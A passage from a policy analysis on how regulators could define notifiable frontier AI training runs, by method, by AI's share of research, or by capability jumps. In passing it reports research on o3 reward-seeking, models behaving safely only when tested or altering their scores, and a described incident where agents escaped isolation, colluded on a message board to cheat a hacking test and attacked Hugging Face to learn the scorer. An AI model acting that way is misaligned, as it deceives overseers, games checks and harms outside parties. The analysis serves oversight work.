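The late version of o3 already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly by making it honest when honesty appeared advantageous. The results are also limited because the trend varied in strength between tasks and OpenAI did not release the versions without safety training.

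A course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), used the same method but failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked rewards. This single small attempt doesn't overturn the finding about o3. But both models were trained with the same kind of objective, so a rule that named that objective would treat them alike even if only one showed the effect.

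Ordinary performance scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when a situation resembled a test, or altering a score they could access. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

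### Why unintended traits spread

Researchers have begun to explain these results mathematically. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the trait's share = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

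Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the others succeed 50 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009. If training makes each kind of attempt more likely in proportion to its reward, the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises by 0.009 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points, in one round. Although nobody set out to reward this thinking, it spreads because it is correlated with success, and after 20 rounds at the same success rates it occurs in about 81 per cent of attempts.

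Real training is messier than this example, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with a common reinforcement learning method. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have a similar aim. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find the pressure behind an unwanted trait and deal with the cause.

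In an earlier theoretical model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied. A skill that suits one task may be useless on the next, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward can help on many tasks. This result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that reward-seeking is all-or-nothing in each attempt. If the conclusion is right, though, a developer could change what its model pursues by adding more kinds of task, without changing the architecture or the type of objective.

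### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator could list methods that always require notice, such as training a model to reason in internal vectors, letting a released model update its own parameters, and training a model mainly through self-play. Developers would know before a run whether they were using a listed method. But the list would omit any method its drafters had not thought of, a problem that lists of dangerous chemicals also have.

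Open-ended wording closes the gap but makes the definition very broad. A version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines frontier methods in *Article II*. The definition includes architectures, training algorithms, data selection, and methods for splitting text into tokens and distributing work among chips, and the list is explicitly incomplete. It excludes only methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so almost every technical decision in a training run would fall within it.

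The regulator could instead ask each developer to file a description of an existing system and report any departure from it. This declared baseline would catch methods that nobody had foreseen. *Article IV* of the same treaty text works similarly. A state would submit the full training code before a run, and an international agency would approve a set of small modifications in advance. The state would then report those modifications when it made them. The agency could also refuse the run, which goes well beyond notification, but a notification rule could still let developers and the regulator agree on minor changes beforehand.

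It would be hard to agree on which changes are minor, because the size of a change to the code may not match its effect on the model. A penalty for long reasoning might take one line of code, but Korbak and colleagues mention that it could make a model skip important steps in its written reasoning. Completely rewriting the software that divides work among chips might not change the model's behaviour.

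The remaining approach is to name the safety property the regulator wants to preserve. A developer would have to give notice if it expected a run to make misbehaviour harder to detect from the model's written reasoning, or if tests during the run showed that it had. Korbak and colleagues propose several tests that could support such a rule. Another model can judge whether the reasoning is clear. Researchers can measure how well the model performs without writing anything, or alter its reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They can also set up situations where models misbehave and count how often a monitor notices, which is the closest of these tests to what a regulator cares about.

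The wording would still need care. *Monitorability Is Trainable* points out that monitoring can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information, because nobody can understand the reasoning, or because the monitor misjudges clear text. In the last case, a developer could fix the monitor without changing the model.

The next table applies the three approaches to four changes. The property in the last column is readable reasoning.

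| Change | List of named methods | Declared baseline | Loss of a named property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new optimiser (the procedure that calculates each parameter update) that trains an equivalent model faster | No notice | Notice, unless agreed to be minor | No notice |
| Looped layers that let the model reason in internal vectors | Notice, if listed | Notice | Notice before the run, if the developer expects a loss |
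| Ten times as much reinforcement learning with the same automatic rewards | No notice | No notice, unless the baseline records the amount | Notice during the run, if tests show a loss |
| A released model that keeps learning from its users | Notice, if listed | Notice | No notice, unless its reasoning becomes less readable |

The extra reinforcement learning is the hardest case. The late version of o3 differed from the early one only because it had more of the same training, which neither a list nor an ordinary baseline would have registered. A rule about readable reasoning might also have missed the change, because o3 often wrote openly about its grader. In the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted on the grader's preferences in 39 to 42 per cent. To catch this, the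 rule would have to name a second property, such as that a model's conduct doesn't depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Each added property needs its own test, and this one requires the developer to fine-tune several copies of the model.

Another property is that safety tests reveal most of what a model can do. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes a recent change that undermines this. Early reasoning models improved as they wrote more, but only up to about the length of the longest reasoning they had produced in training. If that was 100,000 tokens, a million tokens brought no further benefit. Some newer models keep improving well past their training limit, so an evaluator who tests one on a modest token budget may badly underestimate it. Outsiders mostly can't see the change, because they don't know how much computation each task used in training, and the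 developer may have kept the same architecture and type of reward.

### Treaty restrictions on new methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to go further than notification and restrict the research itself. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that limits on computation won't last without such restrictions. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, and inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips.

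Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A similar invention might arrive with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches outside deep learning, which underlies all current frontier models, could need so little computation that a threshold would be useless.

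The draft restricts research on training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically reduce the computation they need. It also restricts research on methods for training outside monitored sites, on better AI chip designs, and on improvements in chip manufacturing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. An international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor, and "banned" work, which they must prevent, and it could redraw the boundary as the field changed.

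Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research. Any method missing from the whitelist would count as new, so the drafters wouldn't need to predict what researchers will invent.

The text that accompanies the book is stricter. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or AI development more efficient, along with all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues' version requires somebody to decide whether an improvement is significant. The book's version avoids that judgement, but it would apply even to a slightly more efficient way of splitting text into tokens.

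Later work on this kind of treaty has focused on enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the same proposal and likewise restricts research that would weaken a computation threshold, while allowing continued use of existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could verify each other's compliance, but explicitly leaves aside which research to restrict. Leaving that question open is a serious problem for a ban, because a misplaced boundary can end a harmless project. A notification rule can tolerate a rougher boundary, because if it covers too much, the usual result is that someone files an unnecessary form.

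### Too many changes and too many secrets

Developers constantly adjust their data, optimisers and graders, and most of these adjustments are harmless. A strict baseline rule could therefore produce more notices than any size threshold, many of them unnecessary. Nobody can yet write a reliable list of harmless changes to exempt because, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't know which training pressures damage readable reasoning, or how much pressure it takes.

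A regulator could let developers report routine changes together, say every three months, and require a separate notice only when a change might affect a named property. This would sharply reduce the number of notices, but developers would decide which changes might affect the property, and they may prefer not to look closely. Requiring the same tests at fixed points in every large run would leave developers less discretion and would also catch unexpected losses of the property.

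Trade secrets are a stronger objection to this definition than to a size threshold. A rival can roughly estimate a run's cost from its size, but it would learn what to build if it found out that looped layers work at large scale. Even the heading under which a developer files a notice could reveal this.

Confidential notice would resolve much of this problem. *Article IV* would require access to training data to be logged and supervised, and would bar the agency from sharing information about a declared run unless it found a violation. A developer could also reveal less by reporting only the property it expected to change. It could say, for example, that it expected its monitor's detection rate to fall from 90 to 60 per cent, without explaining why. A recipient without access to the code would have to take much of that report on trust. Secrecy also reduces safety, because other developers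 planning the same change would not hear that it had weakened someone else's monitoring.

A rule based on readable reasoning could also damage that readability. If a poor monitoring score brought unwelcome attention, developers would have a reason to train their models to score well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that direct training can make reasoning more useful to a monitor, including in models where it had deteriorated, but left open how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. Korbak and colleagues raise a related concern that showing reasoning to users could push developers to make it look safe and so make it less informative.

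A duty to notify creates less of this pressure than a prohibition would, because the developer can report the loss of monitorability and continue training. It also allows changes that are worth making. Korbak and colleagues, for example, think that training a model's reasoning directly might improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss.

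## Defining novelty by how much of the work AI does

A third way to define a notifiable run is by how much of the work AI does. Engineers can write the code, choose the data and decide which experiments to run, or AI systems can do most of this while people check the results, even when the size and method of the run are the same. If each model helps to build a better one, which then does the same, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

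### Why it matters who builds the model

The main concern is that AI development can speed up much more easily than human review can. Reviewers have to run tests, read what the model did and get problems fixed. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and a careful review takes two months. If AI help cuts the interval to three months, the reviewers still finish a month before the next model arrives, but if it cuts the interval to six weeks, the next model arrives before they finish. This concern motivated Amodei's September call to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

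AI can also speed up reviews. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, suggests using AI in outside assessments of developers. But the reviewers would then depend on systems much like the ones they were reviewing.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers invited 182 people and sought out some who had already written on the subject, so the sample wasn't random. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. If the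 first group is right, a duty to notify others that arises at release would miss such models.

### Agents that act during training and testing

People also call an AI system autonomous when it takes actions in the world without supervision. This is a separate danger, and it can arise in a run that people designed from start to finish.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running these models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote a summary under the same title.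 The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The investigation covered only the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the breach.

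These agents were trying to pass a test, not to build a better model, so the recipient of a notice could not have learned about the danger from AI's share of the research. A size threshold would not have singled out the run either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. This internal model was meant for research, so no release report would have described it.

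The behaviour began in training. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and two weeks later another agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

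A regulator could require notice the first time an agent reaches an outside system without permission, even in training. This would be a better trigger than any run that gives agents access to outside systems, because OpenAI had intended to keep its agents offline and could truthfully have answered that many of these runs gave no such access. The duty would have applied from late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, provided that the team that saw the behaviour recognised it as reportable. It would be more like an incident report than advance notice of a run, but it would cover training, which most incident rules leave out.

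### Counting code and decisions

Code is the easiest measure of AI's share of the research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepts into its software, and that a typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

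In July, METR (2026) worked out what the figure might mean for a researcher's total output. One standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, needs only the increase in code, M, and the share of working time that went to coding before AI, β:

gain in output = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 50 per cent, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. All the formulas METR tried gave a gain of more than two times, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. For someone who spent only a fifth of the day coding (β = 20 per cent), the gain would be 8^0.2, or about 1.5 times.

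Another problem with using the share of code written by AI as a trigger is that it can rise by less than 20 points from its current level, however much more of the research AI takes over. If a company moved from AI that writes the code engineers ask for to AI that runs the whole project, the share might rise only from 85 to 95 per cent.

Counting the research decisions AI makes without people comes closer to the original concern, because people are likely to lose track of a project when they stop making its choices. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones. AI has further to go on this measure. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions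 to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

Decisions are hard to count, though. Someone who approves a hundred AI-proposed experiments in an afternoon has formally made a hundred decisions. Recording how often people reject or change a proposal would be more informative, but a low rate could mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewer was tired.

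### Asking staff how much faster they work

AI developers can also ask their employees how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR had expected the speed figure to overstate the gain in value. Such estimates may be too high, and controlled trials have not settled how large the gain is. In early 2025, METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the real gain could be much higher, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that may benefit most.

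Surveys can matter a good deal to a company's safety case. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and recommended larger staff surveys with finer answer options, and evidence that would show changes earlier. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

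An internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code could provide earlier evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. A developer can run such a test before letting a model help with its successor, but the test covers only one narrow kind of task.

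### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The remaining measure is how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough estimate of this made from inside a company. From August to October, METR staff examined internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

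The public part of the evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period. The comparison included models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated these models by when most employees could start using them.

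Several choices affect that number:

| Version of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval, which covers only error in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. METR would not be surprised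 if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods may also have helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thinks that such factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributed 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI help alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

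Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

### Why a twofold speed-up can mean a tenfold one

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The results do not contradict an estimate that the pace of progress has only doubled, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

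Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. Suppose that larger runs used to supply 40 per cent of each year's progress and better methods 60 per cent. To double the total while runs grow at their old rate, methods must supply 160 instead of 60, or about 2.7 times as much. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 2.7², or about 7, times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to about 10, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and need more and more help to keep up the new pace, but stresses that it is very uncertain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold gain in labour productivity very unlikely.

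A "speed-up of two" in a notification rule has no meaning unless the drafters specify what has sped up. The same company in the same year can report eight times as much code, individuals working 12 times as fast and about twice as much progress.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches "dramatic acceleration" when two conditions hold:

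1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computation or other inputs.

The word "expects" is useful in a trigger because it lets a developer answer before the faster progress shows up in finished models. But the first condition depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a stretch when Anthropic's progress was relatively slow. A comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained stretch could give a lower ratio.

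Informed people have disagreed for months about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its risk report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already had.

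The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. If a legal duty to notify had depended on that difference, Anthropic could have sent the notice in August or waited until November, and defended either choice in good faith.

### Proposals for disclosure and delay

OpenAI's blueprint proposes that the government first work out what to measure. It describes recursive self-improvement as possibly the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and says policymakers lack reliable ways to track it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would develop indicators. Developers would share their measurements with the center, and certified outside assessors would check them periodically. OpenAI wants these assessments partly because evaluations at release may not show how abilities develop between releases. The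 blueprint sets no numerical threshold for reporting, and starting a run would not trigger any requirement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes the proposal as a way to give the US government a closer look at AI's role in that work. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

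The most specific proposal would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists such "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days, though it may lengthen the period over time. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future.

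A wait of this kind slows research less than its length suggests, because the previous model keeps helping in the meantime. Suppose a developer produces a new model every 120 days, the old model doubles the speed of progress, and the new one multiplies it by 2.5. The average speed over the 120 days would be:

| Wait | Calculation | Average speed | Loss compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | (14 × 2 + 106 × 2.5) ÷ 120 | 2.44 | 2 per cent |
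| 60 days | (60 × 2 + 60 × 2.5) ÷ 120 | 2.25 | 10 per cent |
| 90 days | (90 × 2 + 30 × 2.5) ÷ 120 | 2.13 | 15 per cent |

The larger benefit is that people have time to examine a model before it shapes the next one. Two weeks is short for that. METR's investigators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, although they were answering a broader question.

A waiting period also needs a notice, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has waited unless they know when the period began. The rule could require notice when a developer has a new frontier model ready to help with AI research. Unlike a speed-up, this event has a date and is under the developer's control. Each company would send perhaps a few notices a year. The rule would still have to define a new frontier model, which brings back the difficulty of telling versions apart.

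### Drawing a line through a gradual change

The researchers in the interview study disagreed about whether governments should set a "red line" for automated AI research, meaning a limit that triggers a major response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems with the idea. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. For example, the share of code written by AI is concrete, but it is a poor measure of control. Engineers have no way to measure "autonomous self-improvement", although the term describes the danger itself. Another participant thought that people talk about self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try", when it seemed to be arriving gradually.

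If automation is gradual, any threshold for AI's share of the work is partly arbitrary, as a size threshold is. It would also become outdated, as a fixed size threshold does. If the rule covered any run where AI wrote at least 80 per cent of the code, Anthropic would already have to report every run. Thresholds based on other measures may soon become outdated too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

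Several of the interviewed researchers who doubted red lines preferred mandatory reporting, which suits a gradual change better. A developer could report each time the measure had moved by a set amount since its last notice. If it reported every doubling in the speed of progress, it would send notices at 2, 4 and 8 times the original rate. Smaller steps would produce more notices, but some would be false. With a confidence interval as wide as METR's, from 1.5 to 2.8, the measure could appear to have moved by a step of 1.3 when nothing had changed. Even notices of doublings would arrive late, because a change in the trend becomes visible only after several models.

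It is easier to tell when AI's role changes. A developer could give notice before it first lets AI choose experiments without a person approving each one, launch a large training run by itself, or change the tests used to decide whether a model is safe. A company normally decides in advance to grant such permissions, so it could send the notice before the run begins. It might also grant them without deciding to, for example if engineers stop reading the proposals they approve.

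Once AI had taken over every role on the list, the developer would have no further changes to report, even though progress might be faster than ever. The rule would then need to rely on the speed of progress, which is uncertain, or on what each new model could do.

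## Defining novelty by a jump in capability

The danger from an AI model depends on what it can do. A model that can break into a well-defended network is a threat whether its training took 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and whether engineers or AI systems wrote the code. The size of a run, its method and AI's share of the work are only clues to how capable the finished model will be. A regulator could instead assess capability directly and require notice when a run produces a model that can do much more than earlier ones.

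A model's ability can rise sharply with little extra computation. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2024. Less than a month later, R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with comparatively little extra computation, scored 139.7. The leading models at the time took nearly six months to improve that much. The Center for Data Innovation says that reasoning models do much of their computing after training, while they answer questions, so the size of the training run is a poor measure of their ability.

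A jump in capability can mean that a model crosses a specified danger threshold, matches or passes the best existing models, or beats the trend by a stated margin. A model can meet one of these definitions but not another.

### Crossing a named danger line

Most developers' safety frameworks name abilities that would make a model dangerous, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this the most common type of threshold. Aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure, but AI has too little history to estimate such probabilities reliably. Abilities are easier to measure than the probability of harm, and they are more closely linked to harm than computation is. The forum accepts that measuring ability alone doesn't account for how people will use the model.

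Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use an existing type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new type. Other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

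These descriptions are close to the actual danger, but they don't include a test score. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its research thresholds, but said ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like.

OpenAI has issued a public warning based on such a threshold. In August 2026, before releasing a new model, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as its first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

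The wording "cannot rule out" would be useful in a notification rule because a developer could give notice while its tests were still inconclusive. But the public had at most about five weeks' warning before the release, and the model already existed by then.

A named threshold also triggers notification only once for each developer. A successor twice as good at hacking as Astra would not cross a new threshold unless the framework had a higher one. A list of dangerous abilities, like a list of training methods, also leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee.

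### Deciding when a model needs new tests

Anthropic has faced a similar drafting problem inside the company, because it had to decide which new models needed a full set of safety tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed them if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo them. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. Automated tests in risky fields showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
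2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so a run with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it could not precisely estimate how much those improvements added. The executive in charge of the policy could also order full tests at any time.

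Comparing each model with the last fully tested one matters more than the exact multiple that triggers testing. Suppose the threshold is four times the effective compute, and a developer makes four models in a row, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step comes near the threshold, but the models have 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the last tested model, so the fourth needs full tests.

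Anthropic had trouble with other numbers in its policy. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that testers would have warning before a model crossed a threshold after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic later conceded that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques.

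The current policy drops the fourfold test. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

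The provision on internal models comes closer to a notification rule because it applies before release. But the policy gives no figure for "significantly", and the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion. The company has less reason to delay that conclusion than it did under the original policy, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

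### Coverage under the June 2026 order

The United States government also tests for a specific danger, but keeps the test secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The order sets no computing threshold. Cyber capabilities are the only ones it tells the agencies to measure, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently fall outside it.

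The order also called for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

The framework could give the government early notice of a run, because developers can ask about unfinished models. But they don't have to ask, and they can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered without knowing the threshold. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to publish the tests, the threshold or a list of covered models. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI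 Testing Framework* that officials were also withholding information about the framework.

Some of this secrecy is defensible, because developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen, and a published hacking test might help attackers. But the government could publish the number of models it has covered without revealing any of the questions.

Official restrictions on models that summer are also hard to connect to the order's definition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the restrictions on Fable 5 had ended, but the agencies had until 1 August to set up their classified tests, so an outsider can't tell whether those tests played any part in the restrictions.

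### Matching the most advanced models

EU law defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can therefore contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than those models.

The Act does not explain how to make that comparison. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests a method based on benchmarks, standard tests that many developers already run. The regulator would collect the scores of many models and use a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Models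 that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so the study treats this combination as a measure of general capability. The regulator would then choose a reference model and use its score on this measure as the threshold.

The study's example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects, GPQA-diamond has very hard science questions, MATH-level-5 has difficult maths problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The regulator would write each result as a fraction of full marks, multiply it by that benchmark's weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25. The table shows this calculation for an invented model.

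| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.820 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.635 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 1.265 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.782 |

The products add up to 6.50, so the model scores 1.25. The study's example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99, so the invented model would count as having high-impact capabilities. If it got only 0.40 on the science questions, its score would be 0.93 and it would not count.

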